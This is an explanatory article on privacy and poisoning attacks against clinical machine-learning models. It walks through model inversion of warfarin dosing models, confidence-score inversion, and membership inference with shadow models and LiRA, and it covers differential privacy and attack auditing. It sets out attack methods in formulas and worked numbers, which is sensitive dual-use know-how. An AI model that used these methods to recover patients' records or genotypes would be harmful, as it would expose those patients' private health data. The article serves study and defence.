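# Data Exfiltration, Model Inversion and Bias Amplification in Clinical AI: How the Attacks Work and How They Are Detected

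## Clinical models and the three threats

A clinical model is a trained program that turns patient data into a prediction, a recommendation or text for use in care. Some read X-rays, others estimate which emergency patients will need a hospital bed, and newer ones draft notes. Developers train them on the records of past patients, often from the same population the model will serve. *Memorisation bias in medical AI* (Knolle, Menten and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of Germany's national breast cancer screening programme, whose model learned from 1.2 million mammograms taken from the population it now screens.

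This dependence on records creates two security problems. Patient information can leak through a model, and someone who tampers with the records a model uses can change the care patients receive. Adversarial machine learning is the study of both problems, and the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST, 2025) maintains a taxonomy of its attacks and defences.

### One classifier from training to use

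CheXpert, a research dataset from Stanford Hospital, holds 224,313 chest radiographs from 64,539 patients. Each radiograph has labels for 14 conditions, which software extracted from the radiologists' written reports. For *Disparate privacy risks from medical AI* (2026), Knolle, Menten and colleagues used CheXpert to train classifiers with about 1.5 million parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model. During training, the classifier takes a radiograph and outputs a probability for each condition. The training procedure compares these probabilities with the labels and adjusts the parameters slightly to reduce the error, repeating this across the whole dataset many times. Every image therefore has some influence on the finished model's parameters, although the model is not designed to store images.

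The developer can then keep the classifier on a server and sell access through an interface, or hand over the model as a packaged file. Veale, Binns and Edwards (2018), in *Algorithms that remember*, note that a packaged file may suit buyers whose queries contain sensitive data, such as medical records. Either way, a radiologist submits a new patient's radiograph and gets back, say, a 78% chance of pneumonia. That radiograph is also patient data, and using the interface sends it to someone else's server.

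Several hospitals can also train a classifier together without pooling their radiographs, using federated learning. Each hospital computes changes to the model's parameters from its own patients' data and sends only those changes, called updates, to a central server that combines them. A generative model produces text, and might write the radiology report instead of scoring the image.

Probabilities, parameters, updates and text can all carry information about patients, though in very different amounts. A probability is one number, whereas a parameter file may hold millions. Some files contain patient records by design. Veale and colleagues point out that a support vector machine, an older kind of classifier, keeps some of its training examples as part of the model, so anyone who receives the model also receives those examples.

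### What an attacker may want

In data exfiltration, an attacker tries to take the patient records themselves out of the place where they should stay. Hospitals have lost data this way for decades through stolen passwords and laptops. An attacker can also take the data out through a clinical model or a system built on one, such as a model file that a hospital allows out of the building or an assistant with permission to read the patient database.

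Model inversion uses a model's outputs or parameters to infer or reconstruct the patient data behind it. In one form, attribute inference, the attacker already knows some facts about a person and infers another. The best-known example is a model for dosing an anticoagulant, from which researchers recovered patients' genetic markers. Another form, gradient inversion, reconstructs training examples from the updates sent during shared training. Membership inference is closely related, but it only determines whether a given person's record was in the training data.

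Whether revealing that someone was in the training data harms them depends on the model. NIST gives the example of a study of patients with a rare disease, where being in the data reveals the diagnosis. For a model trained on a general hospital population, membership may reveal very little. In *An Investigation of Memorization Risk in Healthcare Foundation Models*, Tonekaboni, Stempfle and colleagues (2025) note that an attacker often needs to know a good deal about a person before the membership test works. They argue that detecting membership does not by itself show a privacy risk, especially if the training data contained no names.

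Bias amplification makes care worse for one group. The term covers models that show a larger difference between patient groups than their data contained, and cases where an attacker deliberately enlarges that difference. *Legal protection of personal health information in medical AI applications in China*, a review of the law, describes how even without an attacker, a model can reproduce or amplify existing inequalities when some groups have sparse or incomplete records. Attackers usually amplify bias by data poisoning, which means changing or adding training examples so that the trained model misbehaves. *Health Industry Cybersecurity* (2023), by the Health Sector Coordinating Council (HSCC), a US industry coalition that works with government on security, gives a simple example of poisoning in which someone mixes images of tumours into the examples labelled tumour-free, and the model then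 classifies tumours as healthy tissue.

If the false labels affect only one group of patients, the damage is harder to see. Suppose the group makes up 5% of patients and the model's accuracy for them drops from 90% to 60%. Overall accuracy falls by only 1.5 percentage points, which a hospital could easily attribute to chance. NIST reports that the number of poisoned examples needed to attack a subpopulation is proportional to the group's size, and calls targeted poisoning notoriously hard to defend against.

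Lists of these threats often include two other attacks, model extraction and evasion. Model extraction copies a model by querying it and training a substitute on the answers. This mainly harms the model's owner, although a good copy can help an attacker prepare an attack on the patients whose data trained the original. Evasion alters the input so that the model misreads it. *Threats and vulnerabilities in artificial intelligence and agentic AI models* (Radanliev, Santos and Maple, 2026) describes pixel-level changes to a radiograph, too slight to notice, that could lead a diagnostic system to miss a cancer. Evasion does not change the model itself or disclose anything about the training data.

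### Who attacks, and with what access

An attacker with black-box access can only submit queries and read the answers, while one with white-box access can also read the model's parameters. NIST reserves "white-box" for attackers who also know the training data, and calls everything in between grey-box. White-box attacks are generally stronger, but black-box attacks are more practical because they need only the access an ordinary customer has.

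The typical black-box attacker is an outside user with an account on the vendor's interface, such as a criminal, a competitor or a foreign state. If the vendor ships the model as a file, the same user has white-box access without breaking in.

An approved researcher, by contrast, can already read the patient records, at least with the names removed. In many countries, researchers analyse these records inside a secure research environment, a controlled computing facility that the data may not leave. *An empirical assessment of differential privacy in real-world observational data* describes the British version, which relies on trusted people, ethical projects, secure settings, protected data and outputs that preserve privacy. The researcher may, however, ask to take out other things, including a trained model. Staff cannot read a model's million parameters line by line before releasing it,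 as they can with a table of averages.

A hospital that takes part in federated learning receives the shared model to train it, so it has white-box access and can also change the model. NIST describes how compromised participants send malicious updates to the server. The server is also a risk, because whoever controls it receives every hospital's updates and may try to rebuild patient data from them.

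Finally, an attack can come through a supplier, because hospitals and vendors rarely build everything themselves. They take pre-trained models, training code and software libraries from others. A supplier, or an intruder in its systems, can plant unwanted behaviour before the first patient record arrives. NIST treats designing models that withstand this as an open problem.

There is limited evidence that anyone has carried out these attacks on a hospital. Poisoning requires some control over training, which is difficult to get, and the real incidents NIST describes come from outside medicine: a Microsoft chatbot in 2016, Google's spam filter, and a malware classification service. All three systems kept learning from data that the public could submit.

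### Memorisation

Most attacks on privacy work because of memorisation: a model retains details of particular training examples and not only general patterns. Feldman (2019), in *Does Learning Require Memorization?*, gave this a precise measure. Let $S$ be the training data and $(x_i, y_i)$ one example in it, such as a radiograph and its correct label. Training involves chance, so the same data can produce slightly different models $h$. The memorisation of example $i$ is

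$$\Pr_{h\ \text{trained on}\ S}[h(x_i)=y_i]\;-\;\Pr_{h\ \text{trained on}\ S\ \text{without}\ i}[h(x_i)=y_i].$$

Suppose 95 of 100 models trained on a scan label it correctly, as do 94 of 100 models trained without it. The scan's memorisation is the difference, 0.01, so the models learned almost nothing from it that they could not learn from other scans. For a scan of a rare malformation, the figures might be 95 and 20, a memorisation of 0.75. Feldman suggests a cut-off such as 0.5 for calling a label memorised. Because the measure concerns the label, a high value shows that the scan influenced the model, but not that anyone could reconstruct the scan from the model.

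Feldman argues that good training practice cannot remove this memorization without losing accuracy. Large datasets have a long tail, meaning many kinds of case that appear once or hardly at all. When a kind appears once among $n$ examples, the training procedure cannot tell whether it is an outlier that will never recur or an uncommon kind that makes up about one case in $n$. Retaining the example improves predictions for every later patient of that kind if it is uncommon, and does little harm if it is an outlier, so the best policy is to retain both. In Feldman's worked example, with 50,000 samples from a typical long-tailed distribution, about 17% of the samples appear only once, and a procedure that does not fit them has an error rate about 7 percentage points above the best achievable rate of about 15%.

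A model is most likely to retain the records of patients with rare conditions. Small datasets add to the problem, as *Evaluating Frontier AI Agents as Autonomous Clinical Security Auditors* (2026) notes of models built on small hospital cohorts. *Recent advances in defending the privacy attacks of large language models*, a review of medical uses, reports that models also retain rare and unique text sequences far more often than common ones.

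In the 2026 study of memorisation bias, Knolle and colleagues measured the effect on real records. They trained 200 models per dataset, each on a random half of the patients, and compared the models trained on a patient's earlier records with those that were not. With random forests, which are widely used for tabular data, including the patient significantly changed the prediction for 93.5% of the training records from an emergency department. With logistic regression, a much simpler method, it did so for 0.8%. Some of the change carried over to predictions for the patient's later visits, which no model had trained on, and in one collection of electrocardiograms it was still detectable more than 25 years later.

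It can also do harm without an attacker. When patients returned with a condition absent from their earlier records, models trained on those records were more likely to miss it. The increase in misses was modest and occurred in a simulation where no doctor reviewed the results.

### Differential privacy

If memorisation is the effect of one record on a model, an obvious defence is to put a ceiling on that effect. Differential privacy does this. Take two datasets $D$ and $D'$ that differ in one record, and let $M$ be a training procedure with some randomness in it. The procedure is differentially private if, for every set $E$ of possible results,

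$$\Pr[M(D)\in E]\;\le\;e^{\varepsilon}\,\Pr[M(D')\in E]+\delta,$$

and the same holds with $D$ and $D'$ exchanged. As *Differential Privacy in Machine Learning* (2025) puts it in words, one person's data changes the probability of any output by at most a factor of $e^{\varepsilon}$, apart from a small failure probability $\delta$. A smaller epsilon means stronger protection.

What an epsilon amounts to is easier to see from the attacker's side. Suppose the attacker thinks it an even bet that a certain patient's record was in the training data, and then studies the model. With $\delta$ at zero, the inequality limits how sure the attacker can become:

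| Epsilon | Largest factor | Highest justified certainty |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.11 | 52% |
| 1 | 2.72 | 73% |
| 2 | 7.39 | 88% |
| 5 | 148 | 99.3% |
| 10 | 22,026 | 99.995% |

There is no agreed safe value for epsilon in differential privacy. *Safeguarding biomedical AI*, a review of privacy technologies, reports that consumer applications may accept 5 to 10, while biomedical research often aims for 2 or less. The 2020 US Census used 19.61, which corresponds to a factor of roughly 330 million. This factor is a worst-case limit, and actual leakage can be far lower than it suggests. NIST therefore recommends measuring leakage with trial attacks as well as calculating it.

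Developers obtain the guarantee during training by limiting how much any one example can change the parameters and then adding random noise, as *Differential privacy for medical deep learning* explains. The noise reduces accuracy, and the loss can be largest for underrepresented groups. Feldman's argument implies this, because a rare case helps later patients only if the model can retain it. The guarantee protects only the training data, so it does not stop anyone from copying the model.

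The protection also depends on what counts as one record. If the guarantee applies to each recording, a patient with ten electrocardiograms in the data can influence the model ten times, each time by a limited amount. In the memorisation study, Knolle and colleagues still found significant effects on many records with an epsilon of 1 per recording. Protection per patient nearly eliminated the effects on later visits, but the team achieved it by keeping only one recording per patient, which itself lowered accuracy. Knolle told Physics World (2026) that hospitals and clinics have not widely adopted such privacy tools.

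### Scoring an attack

Researchers usually report the success of an attack as an AUC, the chance that a test scores a true case above a false one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect test gives 1.0. Suppose an attacker scores six patients on how likely they are to be in the training data. The three who were in it get 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4, and the three who were not get 0.6, 0.5 and 0.3. There are nine ways to pair a patient from the first group with one from the second, and the patient from the training data has the higher score in seven of them, so the AUC is 7/9, or about 0.78. The same measure is used for diagnosis, where a high value is desirable.

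To act on the scores, the attacker must choose a threshold. At 0.55, the test flags two of the three members and one of the three non-members, so its false-positive rate is one in three. In a large population, this rate largely determines whether an attack is useful. Suppose 100 of 10,000 people were in the training data and an attack finds half of them. With a false-positive rate of 1%, it also flags 99 non-members, so only about a third of the people it flags are members. At 0.1%, it flags about ten non-members, and five in six of the people it flags are members.

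An average AUC can also hide the people most at risk. If an attack always recognises 10 of every 1,000 members and guesses about the rest, its AUC is 0.505, which looks harmless. Knolle and colleagues audited attacks at the patient level and found near-perfect success against some patients even when the average was close to guessing.

### Three meanings of detection

Papers on these attacks use "detection" to mean three different tasks, and a method that does one well may be useless for the others.

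One kind of detection takes place before release. The developer or an auditor attacks the model on purpose and measures what comes out, for instance by planting artificial records in the training data and checking whether they resurface. The Technical University of Munich (TUM, 2026) reports that its researchers want such checks for every new model, at the level of individual patients.

Another form of detection is finding something already hidden in data or in a model, such as poisoned examples in a training set or patient images inside a file awaiting export. NIST describes tools that search training data for outliers and others that examine a finished model. It notes that searching the data works better when the attacker has poisoned a large share of it than when the attack is stealthy.

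The usual way to detect an attack under way is to monitor the queries sent to a working model. HSCC recommends checking them for anomalies as a defence against model copying, though NIST cautions that a determined attacker with enough resources can evade this defence. Membership inference is even harder to detect, because it may take only one query that looks like any other radiograph. An attacker who has the model file can work offline, where the hospital can't monitor the queries.

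## Recovering patient attributes from a dosing model (from 2014)

The drug warfarin slows blood clotting, and doctors prescribe it widely to prevent strokes. It is hard to dose because one patient may need ten times as much as another. Too little leaves the patient at risk of a stroke, and too much can cause uncontrolled bleeding. Doctors usually start everyone on the same dose and adjust it over weeks of blood tests until they find one that works, called the stable dose.

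Variants of two genes, VKORC1 and CYP2C9, together with age and height, account for about 54% of the variation in dose between patients. Researchers have therefore built dozens of models that predict a patient's stable dose from genes, background and medical history. They often publish the model but keep the patient records private. In *Privacy in Pharmacogenetics*, Fredrikson, Lantz and colleagues (2014) asked whether someone could use such a model in reverse to infer a patient's genes from their dose, an attack they called model inversion.

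The team used records that the International Warfarin Pharmacogenetics Consortium had collected at 21 sites in nine countries. The consortium had already released these records without names, so the team used them to stand in for data a hospital would keep private. The team fitted a linear regression, which predicts the dose as a weighted sum of the patient's characteristics, to 2,644 patients and kept another 853 out of the training data for comparison.

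### What the attacker knows

The attacker wants to learn a patient's genotype for one of the two genes. Everyone has two copies of VKORC1, and the relevant position in each copy is either G or A, so there are three possible genotypes: G/G, A/G and A/A.

The attacker has black-box access to the model and knows the patient's stable dose. They also know how common each characteristic is among the patients and how large the model's errors usually are, because studies often publish both. In one version of the attack, they know the patient's age band, race, height and weight, and in the other they know everything in the record except the genotype.

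The dose isn't public, but a pharmacist, a relative or anyone else who sees the prescription could know it. Few patients would think of it as genetic information.

### How the attack scores each genotype

The attacker tries each possible genotype in turn, asks the model what dose it would predict, and compares the prediction with the real dose. If the attacker knows all the other characteristics $v$, the score of genotype $t$ is

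$$\text{score}(t)=p(t)\;\pi\big(y,\,f(v,t)\big).$$

Here $p(t)$ is the genotype's frequency in the population, $f(v,t)$ is the dose the model predicts and $y$ is the patient's real dose. The function $\pi$ measures how likely the real dose is, given the prediction. For a linear regression, it is a bell curve centred on the prediction, with its width set by the model's published error. When the attacker doesn't know some of the other characteristics, they score every possible combination of them, weight each score by the combination's frequency and add up the results.

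An example with invented numbers shows the calculation. The patient takes 21 mg a week and the model's errors have a standard deviation of 8 mg. The "fit" column gives the height of the bell curve at the real dose, relative to its peak.

| Genotype | Frequency | Predicted weekly dose | Miss | Fit | Frequency × fit | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| G/G | 0.40 | 40 mg | 19 mg | 0.060 | 0.024 | 6% |
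| A/G | 0.45 | 30 mg | 9 mg | 0.531 | 0.239 | 58% |
| A/A | 0.15 | 20 mg | 1 mg | 0.992 | 0.149 | 36% |

The dose fits A/A almost perfectly, but A/A is so rare that A/G remains the better guess. Without the model, an attacker would also have guessed A/G, the most common genotype, but with 45% certainty. Here the model raises that certainty to 58% and nearly rules out G/G. For a patient taking 17 mg, the best guess would instead be A/A, with 52% certainty.

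Fredrikson and colleagues show that no other method makes fewer mistakes on average for an attacker who has only this information. The proof assumes that the characteristics are independent, since the attacker knows how common each one is but not how often they occur together. The researchers note that the attack may do poorly when the characteristics are far from independent.

### How accurate the guesses were

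The attack guessed the VKORC1 genotype correctly for up to 58% of patients, with a multiclass AUC of 0.76. Always guessing the most common genotype would have been right for 36%. To estimate the best accuracy an attacker could achieve, the team also trained a model directly on the patient records to predict genotype. That model was only about 5 percentage points more accurate than the attack, so the published dosing model was almost as useful for predicting genotype as the private records.

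The attack on CYP2C9 failed. About 75% of patients have the most common type, and neither the attack nor the model trained on the records was more accurate than guessing that type every time. The attacker therefore learned almost nothing from the dosing model, even though the accuracy of 75% was higher than the 58% for VKORC1.

The team then ran the attack on the 853 patients whose records had not been used to train the model. Accuracy for VKORC1 was only 3 points lower than for the training patients. The difference persisted when the team split the data in 100 other ways, so it was not due to chance. Because the difference was so small, most of the attack's success did not depend on whether a patient's record was in the training data.

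### Testing the defence on simulated patients

Fredrikson and colleagues next tested whether two differential privacy methods available at the time would stop the attack. One added noise while fitting the regression. The other used noisy counts from the real dataset to generate an artificial one, which anyone could then use to train a dosing model. For each method, they built 100 private versions at each of five epsilon values, from 0.25 to 100, and attacked all of them.

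They also measured how the protection would affect patients, which studies of differential privacy seldom did. Doctors adjust the dose after the first few days, so a poor starting dose may do little harm. To account for this, the team simulated a clinical trial, modelled on a real one, rather than only comparing predicted doses with correct ones. They drew patients from the 853 and assigned their starting doses in three ways: the standard fixed dose, the ordinary genetic model, and a private version of the genetic model. A physiological model simulated how each patient's blood would respond over 90 days, with the dose adjusted at simulated clinic visits. The team used the resulting clotting levels to calculate the risks of stroke, bleeding and death.

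The results for the private regression were as follows, with the risks compared to standard fixed dosing:

| Epsilon | Attack on VKORC1 | Simulated patients |
|---|---|---|
| 1 or less | No better on training patients than on others; about 5 points above the baseline at 1 | Higher risk of stroke, bleeding and death |
| 5 | Significantly better on training patients | Higher risk of stroke, bleeding and death |
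| 20 or more | Close to the attack on the unprotected model | Lower risk of stroke and death; no significant change in bleeding |

At an epsilon of 5 or less, the risk of death or another bad outcome rose by up to 26%. At an epsilon of 20, where the model began to help patients, the formal limit on how much one record can change the probability of a given output is a factor of nearly 500 million. The artificial datasets leaked more about genotype than the private regression did at the same epsilon, with the attack reaching about 63% accuracy. "We couldn't strike a balance," Fredrikson says in the Wisconsin Institute for Discovery's *Researchers Search for New Ways to Balance Big Data and Privacy*.

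No real patients took part in this trial, and the result applies to two early methods on a small dataset. With more patients, the same epsilon requires less noise relative to the pattern the model has to learn. A hospital worried about privacy could also have kept fixed dosing, which reveals nothing about anyone's genes. When the paper appeared, randomised trials had not yet shown that genetic information improves warfarin dosing, so fixed dosing had no proven disadvantage for patients.

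### Attacks on confidence scores

The warfarin attack works only when the unknown characteristic has few possible values, because the attacker must try them all. It had also worked on only one model. In 2015, *Model Inversion Attacks that Exploit Confidence Information and Basic Countermeasures*, by Fredrikson, Jha and Ristenpart, extended the attack to models that return a confidence score with each answer, such as the 78% chance of pneumonia a classifier might report to a radiologist.

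Researchers tested decision trees that customers had published on BigML, a commercial machine learning service. A decision tree sorts people by a series of questions, such as age and income, until each person reaches the end of a branch. BigML let users download some trees along with the number of training examples that had followed each branch, which it used to calculate confidence scores. An attacker who knows most of a person's answers can find the branches that person could have followed and use the counts to judge which is most likely.

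The trees were trained on data from two surveys. One asked Americans how they liked their steak and whether they had ever cheated on a partner, and the other asked about marriage and pornography. In each, about a fifth of respondents answered yes to the sensitive question. The table shows how well the attacks identified these people.

| Survey | Attack | "Yes" guesses that were correct | "Yes" respondents found |
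|---|---|---|---|
| Steak (332 people) | 2014 method, black-box | 85.7% | 21.1% |
| Steak (332 people) | Branch counts, white-box | 100% | 21.1% |
| Marriage (16,127 people) | 2014 method, black-box | 38.8% | 1.0% |
| Marriage (16,127 people) | Branch counts, white-box | 100% | 0.7% |

With the counts, the attack never wrongly flagged anyone, but it missed most of the people it was meant to find. In the marriage survey, it found roughly 20 out of about 3,000. Overall accuracy was about the same as always guessing no, so that measure alone would not have shown that the attack had exposed those 20 people.

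When the team trained new trees on half the respondents, the attacks' share of correct guesses was up to 70% higher for people in that half than for the rest. The difference in the warfarin study was much smaller, at 3 points. Branch counts are a likely reason, since a branch that only a few people followed describes those people closely.

Neither survey was medical, but a hospital that publishes a decision tree with patient counts on its branches would be vulnerable in the same way. The same paper also used confidence scores to recover recognisable faces from facial recognition models, which started a separate line of work on image reconstruction. It found that simple defences, such as rounding the scores, greatly weakened the attacks, but it did not try adapting the attacks to these defences.

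### A fact about a person or about a population

The warfarin result soon met an objection associated with Frank McSherry, one of the inventors of differential privacy and author of the 2016 essay "Statistical inference considered harmful". *Membership Inference Attacks Against Machine Learning Models* (Shokri, Stronati and colleagues, 2016) sets out the argument and applies it to warfarin. The link between VKORC1 and dose is a fact of human biology. Once researchers discover it, anyone can use it to infer something about any patient on warfarin, and patients who were never in the study are just as exposed as those who were. Whoever builds the model can't prevent this by choosing different patients or training more carefully, because any accurate dosing model has to contain the link.

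*Statistical Inference is Not a Privacy Violation* (Bun, Desfontaines, Dwork and colleagues, 2021) made the same argument in a dispute over the US census. Its example is a 40-year-old smoker, Mr S. Medical studies had shown before he was born that smoking causes cancer, so anyone who knows that he smokes can infer that his cancer risk is high. The ten signatories write that those studies did not violate his privacy, and that to say they did "is to define science to be a privacy attack".

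The stricter standard that this argument rejects comes from the statistician Tore Dalenius, who proposed in 1977 that nobody should be able to learn anything about a person from a database that they could not have learned without it. Cynthia Dwork, another inventor of differential privacy, later proved that no useful database can meet this standard. Differential privacy instead limits how much a person's risk increases when their data is included.

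This gives a different explanation for the results of the simulated trial. At an epsilon of 1, the attack and the dosing both mostly failed because the noise had obscured the link between gene and dose that they depended on. A private model trained on far more patients might dose well at the same epsilon, but an attacker could then still use it to infer genotypes because that link would be intact.

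The distinction may not matter much to the patient, because an employer who correctly guesses someone's genotype can misuse the guess whether it came from that person's record or from biology. The harm remains, but the objection does show that adding noise in training is the wrong remedy for it. Controlling who can see the doses and who can query the model would help. Fredrikson and colleagues had suggested that strict access control may be the best answer where privacy and usefulness fundamentally conflict, but this is difficult when the model's formula has been published in a medical journal.

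### Comparing members with non-members

If some of an attack's success comes from biology, an auditor needs a way to separate that part from what the model reveals about its training patients. Yeom, Fredrikson and Jha (2017), in *The Unintended Consequences of Overfitting*, proposed one. Two of them had worked on the original attack. They run the same attack on people in the training data and on people outside it, and define the attacker's advantage as

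$$\Pr[\text{correct guess}\mid\text{member}]-\Pr[\text{correct guess}\mid\text{non-member}].$$

Patterns that hold for the whole population help the attacker equally with both groups, so they cancel out. In the warfarin study, the attack was 22 percentage points more accurate than guessing the most common genotype, but its advantage by this definition was 3 points.

The advantage depends on overfitting, meaning that a model makes smaller errors on its training data than on new cases. Suppose half of all patients have a trait that changes their dose by 10 mg, and the model's typical error is 6 mg for training patients and 8 mg for everyone else. An attacker who guesses whether a patient has the trait by choosing the answer that better fits the dose will be right for 79.8% of training patients and 73.4% of others, an advantage of 6.4 points. If the errors were the same for both groups, the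 advantage would be zero.

It also depends on how strongly the trait affects the prediction, which Yeom and colleagues call its influence. If a trait has no effect on the dose, knowing the dose doesn't help the attacker infer it. If the trait changed the dose by 40 mg, the attacker would be right more than 99% of the time for both groups, and the advantage would shrink to 0.6 points. The model would then look almost harmless by this measure, even though anyone who knew a patient's dose could work out the trait, because the measure is designed to exclude what the model reveals about everyone.

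Yeom and colleagues tested these predictions on 4,819 patients from the warfarin data. As they made the models overfit more, the advantage rose for both genes. An indirect attack worked better than inferring the genotype directly. It filled in each possible genotype and used a membership test to check whether the completed record looked like one from the training data. An attacker who can tell whether a record was in the training data can therefore also use that ability to infer a patient's attributes.

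Shokri and colleagues had pointed out that only someone who already knows the true answers can measure the extra accuracy on members. This limits how an attacker can use it, but a hospital auditing its own model knows the answers. Software for checking models in secure research environments makes a similar comparison, called the attribute risk ratio.

### Choosing the baseline

Francis and Wagner (2024), in *Towards more accurate and useful data anonymity vulnerability measures*, argue that many well-known privacy attacks look serious only because researchers compared them with too weak a baseline, or with none. Their simplest example is an attack that infers the sex of computer scientists and is right 80% of the time because it always answers "male". They apply the same reasoning to the warfarin attack. The model contains no information from the 853 patients outside its training data, so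 the attack's accuracy on them is what an attacker can achieve without violating anyone's privacy. The attack was only 3 points more accurate on patients in the training data. Francis and Wagner call this difference negligible and conclude that the attack was not a vulnerability.

Francis and Wagner measure an attack by how much of the remaining room for improvement it uses:

$$\frac{P_{\text{attack}}-P_{\text{baseline}}}{1-P_{\text{baseline}}}.$$

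Here $P$ is the share of correct guesses. The warfarin attack guessed correctly 58% of the time, so the result is 34% using the most-common-genotype baseline of 36%, but about 7% using the non-member baseline of 55%.

"Negligible" may still be too strong. Three percentage points amount to about 80 extra correct guesses among the 2,644 training patients, and the average could hide a few patients at much higher risk. In the steak survey, the attack identified only a few people, but it was right about all of them.

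Francis and Wagner would also calculate the baseline differently from Yeom and colleagues. They remove some people from the original data, train the best available predictor on the rest, and measure how well it guesses the removed people's secret attributes. An attack on the released model or dataset has to do better than this predictor. In a test on bank records, the two kinds of baseline usually agreed. For one attribute, however, predictions about outsiders were right about 20% of the time when based on an artificial copy of the data, and essentially always when based on the original. Using the 20% figure as the baseline would make a harmless attack look alarming.

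*Disparate Privacy Vulnerability* (2025) takes nearly the opposite position, comparing attacks on the model with what a real attacker could do without it. An attacker with plenty of records from the same population can fill in a missing attribute by ordinary statistics, which the paper calls an ideal imputation attack. An attacker whose records come from a somewhat different population can manage only a practical imputation attack. In tests on occupation groups where the sensitive attribute was unusually predictable, attacks on the model beat practical imputation, even where they did not beat ideal imputation. The paper counts this as leakage because the model gave the attackers something they would otherwise have lacked.

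The comparison with outsiders shows what a patient risks by letting a developer use their record, and the comparison with practical imputation shows what everyone risks when the developer releases the model. For warfarin, the first risk was small, while the second was large when the model was new and shrank as other researchers published the same link between gene and dose.

The choice of baseline can reverse a conclusion. *Towards Better Attribute Inference Vulnerability Measures* (2025) re-examines an attack that the US Census Bureau ran on its own published tables, and that led the Bureau to redesign its privacy protection. The paper finds that the attack showed no vulnerability when compared with simply assigning everyone the majority race and ethnicity of their neighbourhood. Francis and Wagner add that a later version, run by the Bureau's researchers, was right 95% of the time about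 a small group of people who stood out in their neighbourhoods. This exceeded the baseline, but the group made up at most 1% of the population.

Work on health data does not always draw these distinctions. *Democratising Clinical AI through Dataset Condensation for Classical Clinical Models* (2026) studies condensation, which replaces patient records with a much smaller artificial dataset for training clinical models. To test for attribute inference, the researchers train a model to predict one variable in the condensed data from the others, and treat an accurate prediction as a sign of leakage. The variables they predict include measures of kidney function, inflammation and treatment, and, in a separate dataset, the levels of five proteins. But kidney function is related to other blood results in every patient, and a condensed dataset that lost such relationships would be useless for training.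 An accurate prediction could therefore mean that the data reveals information about individual patients or that it describes human physiology correctly. Running the same prediction on patients whose records were not used in the condensation would help distinguish the two.

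## Telling whose records trained a model (from 2017)

In membership inference, an attacker uses a model and all or part of a patient's record to work out whether that patient was in the training data. An auditor who compares an attack's success on members and non-members already knows who was in it.

Finding out whose records trained a model does the most harm when everyone in the training data has the same condition, as in NIST's example of the rare-disease study. Knolle and colleagues give the example of a published model that uses routine blood tests to predict whether immunotherapy will work against a patient's cancer. Someone who learns that a person's blood results trained this model also learns that the person has cancer.

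Researchers also run the test on models where membership reveals little, because it is the simplest way to check whether a model retains anything about individuals. *Evaluations of Machine Learning Privacy Defenses are Misleading* (Aerni, Zhang and Tramèr, 2024) calls membership inference the most general form of leakage, since attacks that recover part or all of a record must extract more than a yes-or-no answer. Some other measurements, such as planting artificial records, require the developer to change the training run. *Membership Inference Attacks From First Principles* (Carlini, Chien and colleagues, 2021) gives this as the reason membership inference became by far the most common audit.

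### Learning from models with known members

Statisticians already knew how to tell whether a given person was in a group from summary statistics about that group. At a security conference in 2017, Shokri and colleagues showed how to tell whether a given record was in a model's training data from the model's answers alone.

Models tend to be more confident about the records they trained on. But an attacker who sees a confidence of 88% can't tell whether that is unusually high, and can't learn what is normal from the target model without knowing whose records trained it. Shokri and colleagues solved this by having the attacker train several imitations of the target, which the paper calls shadow models, on similar data. The attacker knows which records each shadow model trained on, so they query it with records from inside and outside its training data and label the answers "in" or "out". A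 separate classifier learns from these labelled answers to recognise records that a model trained on. The attacker then queries the target model with the patient's record and gives the answer to this classifier, which predicts whether the record was in the training data.

The team tested the attack on hospital stay records that Texas had made public. They used Google's prediction service to train a model on 10,000 stays to predict each patient's main procedure, out of the 100 most frequent, from diagnoses, causes of injury and general details. Half the records in the test came from the training data, so guessing would be right 50% of the time. For half of the procedures, more than 70% of the records that the attack flagged were in the training data. For over 20 procedures, more than 85% were.

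The Texas model correctly classified 66% of its training records and 51% of other records, a clear sign of overfitting, which Google's service gave customers no setting to control. The Google model trained on shopping records overfitted even more, and typically 94% of the records the attack flagged as training data had been used to train it.

An attacker may not need real records to train the reference models. In the shopping test, the team generated artificial records that the target model classified with confidence, and about 90% of the records the attack flagged as training data were still correctly flagged. The method failed for a few rare kinds of shopper because the target model had been trained on too few examples of them to guide the generation.

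Later work showed that much of this setup was unnecessary. In *Privacy Risk in Machine Learning* (2017), Yeom and colleagues labeled a record as training data if the model's error on it fell below a fixed threshold. This was nearly as accurate as the shadow-model attack. *ML-Leaks* (2018) used only one shadow model and removed the need to know the target model's structure.

### Judging each record separately

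A single threshold can mistake easily classified records for members, because a model can be very confident about them without having trained on them. Carlini and colleagues demonstrated this on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten categories. The threshold attack correctly classified 60% of an even mix of members and non-members. But among the 1% of photographs with the smallest errors, which the attack was most confident were members, only 48% were. The 1% with the largest errors were all non-members, as the attack predicted. The attack was therefore good at showing that someone was not in the training data, but revealing this rarely harms anyone.

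Their Likelihood Ratio Attack, or LiRA, compares the model's confidence with what would be normal for that particular record. The attacker trains many reference models, half of them with the record and half without. Each model gives a confidence $p$ in the correct answer, which the attacker converts to $\log\frac{p}{1-p}$. On this scale the values roughly follow a bell curve, so the attacker can fit one curve to each half, with means $\mu_{\text{in}}$ and $\mu_{\text{out}}$ and standard deviations $\sigma_{\text{in}}$ and $\sigma_{\text{out}}$. If the target model's converted confidence is $s$, the attacker calculates

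$$\Lambda=\frac{\mathcal N(s;\,\mu_{\text{in}},\sigma_{\text{in}}^2)}{\mathcal N(s;\,\mu_{\text{out}},\sigma_{\text{out}}^2)},$$

where $\mathcal N$ is the height of the bell curve at $s$.

Suppose that models trained without a certain radiograph average 0.5 on this scale, a confidence of 62%, and models trained with it average 2.0, or 88%. Both standard deviations are 0.6. A score of 2.0 from the target model is then about 23 times as likely if it was trained with the radiograph as if it was trained without it. An attacker who initially thought there was a 50% chance that the radiograph was in the training data can now be 96% sure, and one who thought there was a 1% chance can be 19% sure.

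Carlini and colleagues compared the attacks on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, which has 100 categories. They argue that an attack is dangerous if it can reliably identify even a few people, so they measured how many members each attack found while wrongly flagging only 0.1% of non-members.

| Attack | CIFAR-10: accuracy on an even mix | CIFAR-10: members found | CIFAR-100: accuracy on an even mix | CIFAR-100: members found |
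|---|---|---|---|---|
| Error threshold | 59.4% | 0.0% | 78.0% | 0.0% |
| Shadow models | 59.6% | 0.3% | 74.5% | 1.6% |
| LiRA | 63.8% | 8.4% | 82.6% | 27.6% |

On CIFAR-100, the simple threshold was right 78% of the time without reliably identifying anyone.

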